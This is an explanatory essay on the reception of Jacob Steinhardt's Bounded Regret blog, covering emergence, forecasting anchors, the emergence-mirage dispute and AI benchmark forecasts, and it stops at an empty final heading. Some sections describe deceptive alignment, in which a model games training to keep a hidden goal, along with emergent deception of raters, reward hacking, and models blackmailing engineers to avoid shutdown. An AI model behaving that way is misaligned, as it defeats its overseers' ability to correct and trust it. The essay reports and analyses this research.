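# The reception and influence of Jacob Steinhardt's Bounded Regret in AI safety debates

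## What the blog argued and how it reached AI safety readers

Bounded Regret is the blog of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of it concerns AI safety, the study of how increasingly capable AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of its essays also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people who work on or worry about AI safety discuss each other's arguments.

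Steinhardt has worked in machine learning since 2011. He earned his doctorate at Stanford, worked at OpenAI and helped organise reading groups on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, and his group created MMLU, a multiple-choice test of exam knowledge that LawZero's short biography, *Jacob Steinhardt*, calls the most common measure of AI ability. He is now an associate professor of statistics and, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds public tools for inspecting AI systems.

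LessWrong is a community blog that began with the study of human reasoning and became one of the main venues for public writing on AI risk. Its companion site, the Alignment Forum, hosts more technical work on alignment, and posts there also appear on LessWrong. Steinhardt's username on both is jsteinhardt. Of the twenty posts listed under that name between April 2022 and March 2025, eighteen link to Bounded Regret. Those eighteen cover subjects from AI risk to how to hold a productive group meeting.

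The copying was somewhat haphazard. LessWrong's moderators imported the HTML of Steinhardt's posts, which broke his formulas because he marked them with dollar signs, and LessWrong's software has to allow for dollar signs that refer to money. He complained in one comment that nothing showed readers where the posts came from. The page header did contain a link, but it was hidden on phones. He also left it to the moderators to keep the copies up to date, so corrections on the blog may not have reached forum readers.

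That list of posts ends with two about Steinhardt's new organisation, Transluce: a letter introducing it in October 2024, and a March 2025 post on Docent, its tool for analysing long transcripts of AI agents. In a later post, *Oversight Assistants*, he argued for training specialised AI systems solely to help people supervise other AI systems, and promised a follow-up. In another, *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, he urged technically skilled people to build tools that make regulation feasible, much as infrared imaging of methane leaks from space led the EU to set satellite-verified standards for fuel imports. The news aggregator PulseAugur picked up both later posts from the Bounded Regret feed, and both were online by February 2026.

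### Two approaches to AI risk

The essays that matter most for the blog's reception began in January 2022 with *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to a series of the same name. In it, Steinhardt described two ways of thinking about the risks of future machine learning systems. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach start from existing systems and work on problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but look likely to grow. People who take the Philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and reason about how these would behave. They consider thought experiments that no present system could act out, such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

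The two camps sometimes agree for different reasons. Both expect trouble from misaligned objectives, where a system pursues something other than what people want. An engineer would cite Facebook's recommender system, while someone on the Philosophy side would cite the conceptual arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and add that the problem could threaten humanity's survival. Both also care how systems behave on inputs unlike their training data. Engineers see the difficulties of self-driving cars as a central example. The Philosophy side sees those difficulties as temporary, since more data should fix them, and worries about situations where people could not supply the right data even in principle.

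Steinhardt came from the Engineering side but had more sympathy for Philosophy than the median machine learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at "~0%". By 2022 he thought most of his colleagues significantly underrated Philosophy. He also thought its adherents underrated empirical data, and that neither camp had a satisfactory way of thinking about future risks. His most unusual claim was that taking the Engineering approach seriously leads to giving thought experiments real weight. He argued for this in a series of posts, published every Tuesday.

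### Emergence

The title comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in a 1972 essay that quantitative changes can lead to qualitatively new phenomena. Steinhardt uses *emergence* for a qualitative change that results from an increase in scale, and *phase transition* for cases where the change is sharp. Uranium is a sharp case, because it sustains a chain reaction only when the pile is large enough.

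Steinhardt's main recent example from AI was few-shot learning, a language model's ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 to predict text, and the ability appeared as the models got larger, without anyone designing it. On few-shot translation, GPT-3 models rose from 5 to 25 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, between 100 million and 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The curve for GPT-2 was less stark. Steinhardt took this to mean that the size at which an ability appears depends on training data and other factors, which did not affect his basic point.

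Steinhardt then used trend extrapolation to argue that trends in AI would break more and more often. He counted four such shifts in the history of the field: cheap storage, which made learning from data practical around 1995; enough computing power for deep neural networks around 2015; few-shot learning in 2020; and in 2021 "grokking", where a network that has already memorised its training data abruptly starts to get unseen cases right. The gaps between these shifts were shrinking, and a forecaster who believes in extrapolating trends should expect that to continue. Four hand-picked events are weak evidence for a claim about frequency. Steinhardt conceded in a footnote that selection and recency bias had probably affected the list, but he thought a more careful list would support the same point, and offered to bet on it.

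### Three anchors

If trends keep breaking, forecasters need something else to base predictions on. Steinhardt addressed this problem on January 18, 2022, in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*. By "anchor" he means a class of things broadly analogous to future AI that can be used to predict it. Current systems are the obvious anchor, but they lack whatever has yet to emerge. Humans are another anchor, since one can list what people do well and present systems do badly, and assume that a sufficiently advanced system will do those things too. This approach leaves open how soon that will happen, and it tempts people to read human psychology into machines.

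The third anchor is an ideal optimiser, a system that always finds the action that best serves its objective. Its predictions often strike people as far-fetched because they clash with how current systems behave and lack the intuitive appeal of comparisons with humans. Steinhardt valued the anchor because it was independent of both. He acknowledged that it ignores most of what researchers know about neural networks, namely that they often generalise in natural ways, that people can look inside them, and that training changes them smoothly. He thought this made researchers who relied on the anchor too pessimistic.

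Steinhardt also used thought experiments that did not involve perfect optimisers. In one, he asked what would happen if an agent learned mostly from its context while in use, instead of during training. Its behaviour might then depend less on what its developers had rewarded and more on whatever drives it had. The change could also be sudden, because learning from context is much faster than training.

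In an addendum, *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave his anchors numerical weights. Current systems got 4, complex systems (such as brains, economies and ecosystems) got 3, and thought experiments got 2. Humans got 0.3, less than evolution at 0.5, because he trusted broad reference classes much more than single examples. He would have accepted someone else reversing his two-to-one preference for current systems over thought experiments, but he called a five-to-one ratio in either direction indefensible and believed many people implicitly held one.

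### The deceptive alignment thought experiment

In the next essay Steinhardt took the optimiser anchor and followed it to an uncomfortable place. Deceptive alignment is the scenario in which a model behaves as intended during training so that it can pursue a different goal once deployed. His version has two reward functions. The designers score each of the model's actions with an extrinsic reward, R, and after each step they adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The model, by assumption, is a perfect optimiser of some other, intrinsic reward, r. At step t it picks its action *a* so as to maximise

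r(aₜ) + γ·r(aₜ₊₁) + γ²·r(aₜ₊₂) + …

where γ is a discount factor close to 1, so that rewards far in the future count almost as much as rewards now. When training ends, the designers deploy the model and stop adjusting it.

In the first case, a model looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest r. The designers score that action poorly and shift the parameters towards actions that do well on R, so training gradually removes the behaviour that served r.

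A model that maximises the whole sum does better by picking the action with the highest R at every training step. The designers then see exactly the behaviour they wanted and have nothing to correct, so the parameters stay as they are and the intrinsic goal reaches deployment intact. Once deployed, the model can always pick the action with the highest r without risk of modification. If training lasts a thousand steps and deployment a million, the reward it forgoes in training is small compared with what it gains in deployment, provided γ is close enough to 1.

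The argument depends on generous assumptions. Steinhardt noted that real training keeps nudging a model's parameters even when its actions are already optimal, because training is noisy. The argument also assumes that the model can tell training from deployment.

When he first heard the argument he found it crazy. On reflection he traced that reaction to two things machine learning systems were bad at, long-term planning and understanding their own training process. Both are useful for a wide range of tasks, so he expected them to emerge in powerful models without anyone designing them, and he came to discount the objection. He kept four others:

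- It is unclear why the model would come to optimise a reward function at all. A deceptive model gets a perfect training score, but so does a model with the intended goal. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.
- Reward functions are simpler than policies (complete rules for acting), and systems typically learn them faster. By the time a model can make long-term plans it should already have a very good representation of the intended reward, and most of its internal machinery may go into earning that reward in the straightforward way.
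- A misaligned model would probably not be of this particular type. Most agents, people included, do not maximise any reward function except in a trivial sense.
- Deceptive alignment is a specific and complex story about the future, and such stories are almost always wrong.

Only the point about how early systems learn the intended reward gives a positive reason to expect a well-behaved model. The other points cast doubt on the details of the story more than on the danger, and Steinhardt concluded much the same. He expected something like the scenario, but different in many details. He thought the outcome would depend on inductive bias in ways nobody understood, and he did not find this reassuring. He doubted that neural networks would be literal optimisers, but thought they would probably have drives, somewhat as people have hunger and curiosity, and that these could be enough to cause similar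 trouble. The exercise made him more interested in supervising how a model arrives at its outputs, for instance with interpretability tools, which researchers use to read a network's internal states.

Steinhardt used Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium in Chicago, to illustrate what AI researchers lacked. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with a 57th and nobody in control, it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone in the vicinity. Fermi knew from theory and constant measurement where the threshold was, and he had cadmium rods ready to damp the reaction. Steinhardt thought AI researchers had neither the theory nor the measurements, but that they could develop both.

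### What carries over from present systems

Steinhardt aimed the last of his four arguments at the Philosophy side. In his summary of *More Is Different for AI*, he wrote that his biggest disagreement with that side was his belief that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. This is in slight tension with the claim that trends keep breaking. He answered that a finding can still hold after the trend around it breaks, if researchers think hard about what should generalise and what might stop it from doing so.

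His best evidence was adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations, often invisible to people, that cause a network to make mistakes. Networks had changed qualitatively at least twice since researchers discovered these examples in 2013, and as far as he knew all networks were still vulnerable. A second finding, that training on more and better general data reduces the number of examples a model needs for a new task, had held from about 2016 to the arrival of few-shot learning. He also cited biology, where a group of researchers had chosen viruses that infect bacteria as a model system and made discoveries that held for far more complex organisms. He granted that neural networks, unlike living things, don't share an ancestry.

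He described his third case from deep learning as a prediction. He put networks at about 8 on a scale from 0, where a network behaves randomly in unfamiliar situations, to 10, where it behaves exactly as intended. Much of his optimism about alignment rests on this number. If a network generalises in one of a few natural ways, then doing what people want is probably one of them, and a modest amount of extra information should pick it out. Scoring outputs alone cannot provide that information, since a deceptive model and an honest one give the same outputs during training, so he looked to better interpretability tools. He accepted that measurements would be no use against a deceptive AI much smarter than people, and saw the task as steering training well away from ever producing one.

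The series leaves open when any of this might happen. Forum readers call estimates of when AI will reach human-level or transformative ability *timelines*, and they often state other beliefs relative to them. For example, Steinhardt once put the chance of an existential catastrophe at something like 25% given "10-year timelines", which was higher than his overall figure. Other posts on the blog dealt more directly with dates. In July 2022 and August 2023, he reviewed how forecasters' predictions of AI test scores had fared on benchmarks including MMLU and MATH, his group's collection of competition mathematics problems. In June 2023, he described GPT-2030, a hypothetical large model with the abilities, speed and computing resources he projected for 2030.

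## Whether the emergence essays connected machine learning and alignment research

Readers who already worried about AI liked *More Is Different for AI*. LessWrong's moderators curated the series, promoting it to the site's readers, because of its accessible framing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher who posts as Vika, praised it. But Steinhardt also wanted to reach colleagues in machine learning who gave such arguments almost no weight, and approval on LessWrong is weak evidence that he reached them. A small survey comes closer to testing whether he did.

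### The Gates and Burns pilot

In December 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns published a pilot study of how machine learning researchers react to introductory writing on AI safety. They drew participants at random from people who had papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Twenty-eight people rated most of the readings, and one or two more rated some of them. All participants got the same material in the same order, which took about three and a half hours and was part of a longer paid survey.

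Steinhardt's entry consisted of the introduction and first three posts of his series. The others were:

- Gates's own talk on interviews with AI researchers
- an essay by Sam Bowman urging language researchers to engage with safety
- John Schulman's post on common arguments about alignment
- a short 2014 essay by Stuart Russell
- Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research
- Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
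- a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Participants scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns summarised the scores as a rough order with ties, which gives these places:

| Reading | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2= | 2 |
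| Bowman | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Schulman | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| Cotra | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular among effective altruists. Gates and Burns also thought highly of them, but concluded that material that works in that community may not work on machine learning researchers, who preferred pieces that were more technical, less philosophical and written by a fellow researcher. In written comments, participants said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears, and asked for empirical evidence. Somewhat surprisingly, the winning essays argue for more philosophy in machine learning. Steinhardt makes the case using storage prices and translation scores, which may be why these researchers tolerated it.

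*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, repeats this finding and adds that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

### The 2023 post and the talk at OpenAI

Steinhardt returned to the subject in early 2023 with *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, which offered two principles for trying to predict which abilities would emerge next. First, if an ability would help a model predict its training data better, it will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. Second, as models grow and see more data, complex strategies tend to displace simple ones. For example, asking a model to reason step by step before answering improves the performance of large models but harms that of small ones, which get confused by their own reasoning.

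Steinhardt applied both principles to deception, which he defined as fooling a human supervisor instead of doing the task, because fooling the supervisor earns at least as much reward. He used an example to show how deception could appear suddenly. Raters score answers from 1 to 7, giving 6 to a good honest answer, 6.5 to an undetected deceptive answer, and 1 to a detected one. If the model escapes detection with probability p, deception earns 6.5p + (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 6 only when p is above about 91%. A model whose chance of escaping detection rose from 90% to 92% would therefore switch from never deceiving to always deceiving. He expected the change to be more gradual in reality, since the chance of escaping detection varies between questions.

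His other worry was optimisation, which in this post means choosing from a wide range of actions by their long-term consequences. He thought even models trained only to predict text would learn much of what this requires, because people write with plans in mind and write about others who have plans. He gave more than a 50% chance that deception and optimisation would both lead to reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

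On February 26, 2023, Steinhardt summarised the post "in three slides" during a talk at OpenAI, *Aligning Massive Models*. He said he wanted to connect failures in current systems to the ones people predict for future systems. His opening example came from a traffic simulator used by civil engineers, in which an AI drives one car and earns reward for raising the average speed of all cars. With a small network, the car learned to time its merge onto the highway. With a larger one, it learned to park across the on-ramp, so that no other car could get on and the cars already on the highway went very fast. The reward was flawed in both cases, but the flaw only mattered once the network was large enough. This example connects the two fields much better than a perfect optimiser with a secret goal, because the simulator exists and anyone can see what went wrong.

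TYPE III AUDIO also published a narrated version of the post among the readings for the governance course of AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of introductory courses. The course is for people who have already chosen to learn about AI safety, so it extends the essays' reach but is not evidence that they persuaded anyone.

### Did the essays please by leaving out the risk?

Commenters on the pilot survey mainly complained that Steinhardt's essays had won by avoiding the difficult part. One suggested that the essays were easy to defend because they argued for nothing controversial, made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment. This commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and hear the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.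 Another pointed out that an article that never mentioned AI risk could have won on the survey's three ratings. Several people thought the survey should have asked how much each reading changed participants' minds.

Gates agreed that the readings differed in content as well as presentation, and that the write-up had not emphasized this enough. Whether the difference matters depends partly on whether researchers have to think in terms of existential risk to do useful alignment work, which people in the field still dispute. It also depends on what researchers think after reading gentler material, and Gates had no data on that. A third commenter defended the gentle approach, arguing that essays that fit readers' existing views might start them thinking about the topic, and that a few months later they might be more open to the stronger arguments or arrive at them on their own. This alarmed someone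 else, who wanted the community to select arguments for their truth and not their persuasiveness. The third commenter replied that the approach involved no false claims, and that a sceptic would be welcome to use the same method to argue the opposite case.

The complaint is only partly right about what participants read. In the introduction, Steinhardt describes the view that misaligned objectives could threaten humanity's survival, although he attributes it to the Philosophy side. The last of the four pieces is built around the deceptive alignment thought experiment, so "barely mentions alignment" is unfair. However, Steinhardt doesn't argue in any of the four that catastrophe is likely, and a researcher could agree with nearly all of them without accepting that it is. The ranking also counts against the complaint, because Gates's talk came second even though the complainant describes it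 as being about alignment and existential risk from start to finish.

The author's standing may explain the responses as much as the subject does. One reader proposed rerunning the study with Cotra's essay attributed to well-known machine learning researchers. Gates thought status clearly mattered but had neither the money nor the access to researchers to test it. Gates's own result is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because participants knew who was running the survey, though they seemed willing to criticise the talk.

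With 28 people, small differences in the ranking mean little. The participants were also willing to spend hours on a survey whose organisers plainly supported safety work, and Gates and Burns had chosen mostly short pieces aimed at machine learning researchers. The fixed reading order could have helped Steinhardt, whose essays came after the brief pieces by Russell and Bowman and just before Carlsmith's. Still, he came first on every rating, which is a clear result for a sample of this size. Machine learning researchers will therefore probably read these essays willingly and find them sensible, which is useful to know when choosing what to send them. It is unknown whether any of the 28 did anything differently afterwards.

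### Objections to the argument

Some forum readers were less impressed. One complained that Steinhardt made the Engineering approach look worse at predicting qualitative change, even though all his evidence for such change came from Engineering. This reader thought he had shown, at most, that sudden shifts are hard for everybody to predict, and asked whether the Philosophy approach had ever made better predictions.

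Steinhardt answered that he considered neither approach inferior. He thought the default in machine learning was about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he would advocate something closer to 50/50. He put himself at 70/30, "since I love data", and found 30/70 reasonable too, but could not see a justification for 95/5 in either direction. This clarifies his position but does not supply the track record the reader had asked for. His 2023 post partly supplies one by testing his principles against past cases. The first principle fits few-shot learning and arithmetic, both of which help a model predict text. It fits step-by-step reasoning less well, and Steinhardt used the second principle to cover that. Principles chosen with known cases in view will fit those cases, so the real test is whether they hold for deception and optimisation.

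Koen Holtman, another alignment researcher, objected that Steinhardt had defined "engineering" too narrowly. The objection has some merit, because people who design bridges and reactors spend much of their time on failures that have never happened. Fermi's uranium pile, which Steinhardt himself used as a model of good practice, was engineering of that kind. His "Engineering" approach is closer to the habits of machine learning researchers, who mostly work by trial and measurement. His case against relying on trends alone does not depend on the label, but the label may have made the camps look further apart than they are.

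One reader of the deceptive alignment post raised a more basic doubt. The reader could not see how training would lead a model to pursue something entirely different from its reward, such as pleasing its human masters now so that it could do something else later. The reader thought this would take self-awareness, which was hard to imagine in a network that passes information in only one direction, without loops. Someone replied that networks as capable as humans would probably have loops. The reader agreed, but noted that networks with loops are harder to train, which was one reason the field had moved to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The reader found the argument "roughly plausible" but too far removed from any real system to be convincing.

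Steinhardt had already raised a similar doubt. His 2023 definition of deception avoids the problem because it requires only that an answer mislead the supervisor and that misleading them be rewarded, not that the system have intent or self-awareness. By that standard he could point to existing cases, such as chatbots that wrongly claimed not to know an answer, perhaps because raters punish hedging less than contradiction. But this makes the claim more modest, since a chatbot that hedges because raters like hedging has no hidden goal to pursue once deployed.

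### From blog post to standard definition

The series had its clearest effect on academic vocabulary. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., June 2022) gave a general definition of emergence, described as "adapted from Steinhardt (2022)" and rooted in Anderson's essay. Its sixteen co-authors came from Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina. The paper also cited Steinhardt's earlier writing in a passage on risks that might emerge with scale. Steinhardt cited the paper in his 2023 post as a good summary of new examples.

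"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" defined emergence more narrowly than Steinhardt had. It counted an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and on its graphs performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. On three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and those with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. Steinhardt had used *emergence* for gradual changes too and kept *phase transition* for the sharp ones. In the version that spread, emergence was sharp and could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

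The definition spread widely, sometimes without Steinhardt's name. According to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, the paper has more than 5,500 citations. The survey quotes the definition and traces it directly to Anderson. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) objects that some studies call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it, and argues for a richer concept from complexity science.

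### The mirage dispute

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers kept score. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits, and gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability p⁵. Now let p rise steadily as models get larger:

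| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole sum right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Plotting the share of sums that models get entirely right shows almost no success and then a sudden jump, while counting the wrong digits in the same answers gives a straight line.

Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. They even produced "emergent" abilities in image models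 by choosing a strict enough measure. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, presented the result as a reason to perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable AI.

Wei and his co-authors had anticipated some of this. They had noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had found that models improved on a smoother measure while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers to credit, and because they could not use the smoother measure to predict when the jump would come.

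Later work has mostly favoured a middle position. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on MMLU and a Chinese exam using two continuous measures, including the probability a model gives to the right answer, and still found the tipping point.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the disagreement to researchers training only one model at each size. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could add numbers longer than any in training and one that could not. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but a researcher with one model per size would see a jump whenever the next model fell in the other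 cluster. The clusters remained when the team used a continuous measure. The team also reset part of a small language model and retrained it, repeating this 80 times, and found the same pattern on MMLU. Some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others scored near zero.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of what changes inside a model when a capability emerges. It examines saved snapshots of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, from ten training runs at each size. On a simple repetition task, the probability a model gave to the right answer stayed tiny for thousands of steps and then rose sharply, at a different point in each run. Larger models reached this jump earlier on average, and some small ones never did. The jump coincided with changes in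 attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier words to use. Copying the new attention patterns into the snapshot from just before the jump enabled it to do most of the task too.

A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which ones reflect a real change inside the model. That seems right. Someone who wants to know when a model will become useful or dangerous cares whether it gets whole sums right, and going from 3% to 59% is a qualitative change by any ordinary standard. But Steinhardt also argued that such changes can't be predicted by extrapolating trends, and this claim is weaker because a better measure would have kept the trend visible for part of the evidence. The experiments that found real jumps used small models or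 retrained parts of them, so they don't establish how often the largest systems make such jumps.

### Recent evidence on strange failures

In the essays, Steinhardt also expected failures that would look alien by the standards of 2022, and he expected networks to generalise in fairly natural ways. Researchers can now test both claims on capable models. In 2026 Anthropic published work relevant to both, though there is no sign that his essays prompted it.

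*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from tests the year before, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's companion page, *Teaching Claude why*, reports a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. The blackmail fits the first claim well, because nobody had set out to build a model that blackmails people. It does not establish deceptive alignment, however, because it does not show that good behaviour in training was a pretence.

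How they reduced the problem matters more for the second claim. Training older models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a rather different situation, cut the models' own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. So good behaviour can carry over to situations quite unlike the training, as Steinhardt hoped, but whether it does depends heavily on what the model learns from.

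Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They added a stage before alignment training in which a model reads synthetic documents about its spec, the written statement of how it should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had described. This fits Steinhardt's earlier warning that good behaviour in training leaves open which goal a model has learned. The researchers also used the documents to influence which values a model learned, which substantially reduced misbehaviour like blackmail.

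## How the benchmark forecasts entered the debate about AI timelines

When Steinhardt wrote that trends in AI would keep breaking, his research group was already running a contest that would show how forecasters handle such a break. The contest began in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years with larger payouts for the later dates.

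The group had created two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well image classifiers withstand adversarial examples.

The MATH forecast surprised him most. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems, and the forecasters' median for 2025 was 52%. Steinhardt said this "just seems wild to me", and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong. A Google model then scored 50.3% in the first year:

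| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Participants had given probability distributions as well as single numbers, so Steinhardt could check how surprised they should have been by the results. A 90% credible interval is the range to which a forecaster assigns 90% of the probability. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, about one result in ten falls outside it. Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside. With four independent questions, that would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But these questions weren't independent, because both misses came from the rapid improvement of large language models, so they may reflect a single surprise.

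Google published its MATH result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

### The case for shorter timelines

In his July 2022 review of the contest, Steinhardt argued that the median machine learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the forecasters. He had no recorded predictions to prove this, but he had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and he thought his colleagues expected slower progress still. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He also worried that progress had fallen short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark, which suggested that capabilities were improving faster than safety.

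Many readers concluded that if the people paying closest attention underestimate the pace of AI progress, their dates for human-level AI are probably too late as well. The MATH result makes this inference tempting, because a score that forecasters had expected in about four years arrived in less than one.

One LessWrong reader said the review had made them feel "more doomy about AI risk" than any other post on the site that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason". It disturbed them to see well-regarded forecasters give something a tiny chance and then watch it happen. Another reader asked whether Steinhardt still believed that human-level AI was 80 years away, as they remembered him arguing at earlier meetings. A third wondered about raising money to bet on its arrival by 2025, which might push forecasters to think harder.

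One reader, who hoped mathematics would survive as a profession for another decade, was surprised at how little the forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had moved on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Another reader replied that it had moved quite a lot, from ten years away to seven. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, about four years earlier than even the revised forecast.

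Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper made the case most fully in 2023, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They discussed the contest together with surveys in which researchers predicted when AI would reach various milestones. In a mid-2022 survey, researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. Cotra and Piper concluded that most people had severely underestimated language models in 2021 and that many experts would soon be surprised again. They did not claim that experts always underestimate progress. In a 2016 survey, researchers had been too pessimistic about language and too optimistic about games and robotics.

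People have continued to use the old MATH forecast in arguments. In a later discussion, a commenter compared it with a score of at least 97.3% on MATH-500, a subset of the test, and argued that forecasters who reason from comparable past cases will be "spectacularly wrong" about the arrival of superintelligence, because it has no such cases. Another commenter replied that benchmarks do have them, since researchers have built enough tests to estimate how long AI systems typically take to score highly on a new one. The harder problem, this commenter said, is measuring superintelligence with a benchmark at all. The first commenter agreed that such estimates would work for a while, but expected them to fail eventually because of AI's contribution to its own development.

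### The case for caution

According to the same reply, Hypermind had paid badly and had prevented forecasters from expressing wide uncertainty. Steinhardt had raised both problems himself. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's question. On some questions the interface limited how widely a forecast could be spread, which would make credible intervals too narrow. The participants may also have been better at forecasting geopolitics, the usual subject of such contests, than AI.

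Eli Lifland, who had published his forecasts, is a good test case for the complaint about the interface. In 2021 he criticised the caps and said he wanted all of his forecasts to be substantially wider. He was also more sceptical than the crowd about MATH, and thought Steinhardt deferred to the crowd too much. In his review, Steinhardt cited him as a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record on general forecasting questions) whose MATH prediction had missed by even more than the crowd's.

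Lifland corrected several details in the comments. He was not officially a superforecaster, and the graph Steinhardt had reproduced belonged to a different question. He said his actual MATH forecast was "not really more flattering" and called it quite poor. He had not reached the cap on the MATH question, though a more flexible interface would probably have led him to put more weight on high scores. Even then, he thought it 90% likely that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile. He gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. The interface may therefore explain some of the MMLU miss but very little of the MATH miss. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland still finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, which shows that many other forecasters made the same error.

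Steinhardt answered the complaints with a separate forecast. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool that accepted any distribution. The 50.3% result arrived four years early and was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only a one-in-four chance of a higher score by 2026. This deals well with the objections about pay, skill and software.

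It does not address the best objection in the thread, which is that nobody should have been confident about MATH in the first place. When the contest began, researchers had published results for only a couple of models and had not yet tried step-by-step reasoning on the test. A low score under those conditions is weak evidence of how hard a benchmark will prove. The commenter who made this point thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% in the first year more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

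If this is right, the forecasters' main fault was overconfidence, and the remedy is to widen forecasts in both directions. For timelines, that would mean giving more weight to both very early and very late dates. Moving the whole estimate earlier makes sense only if forecasters repeatedly underestimate progress. One year's results could not show whether they do, and Steinhardt later gave a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), on what people should and should not conclude from those results.

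### How later forecasts fared

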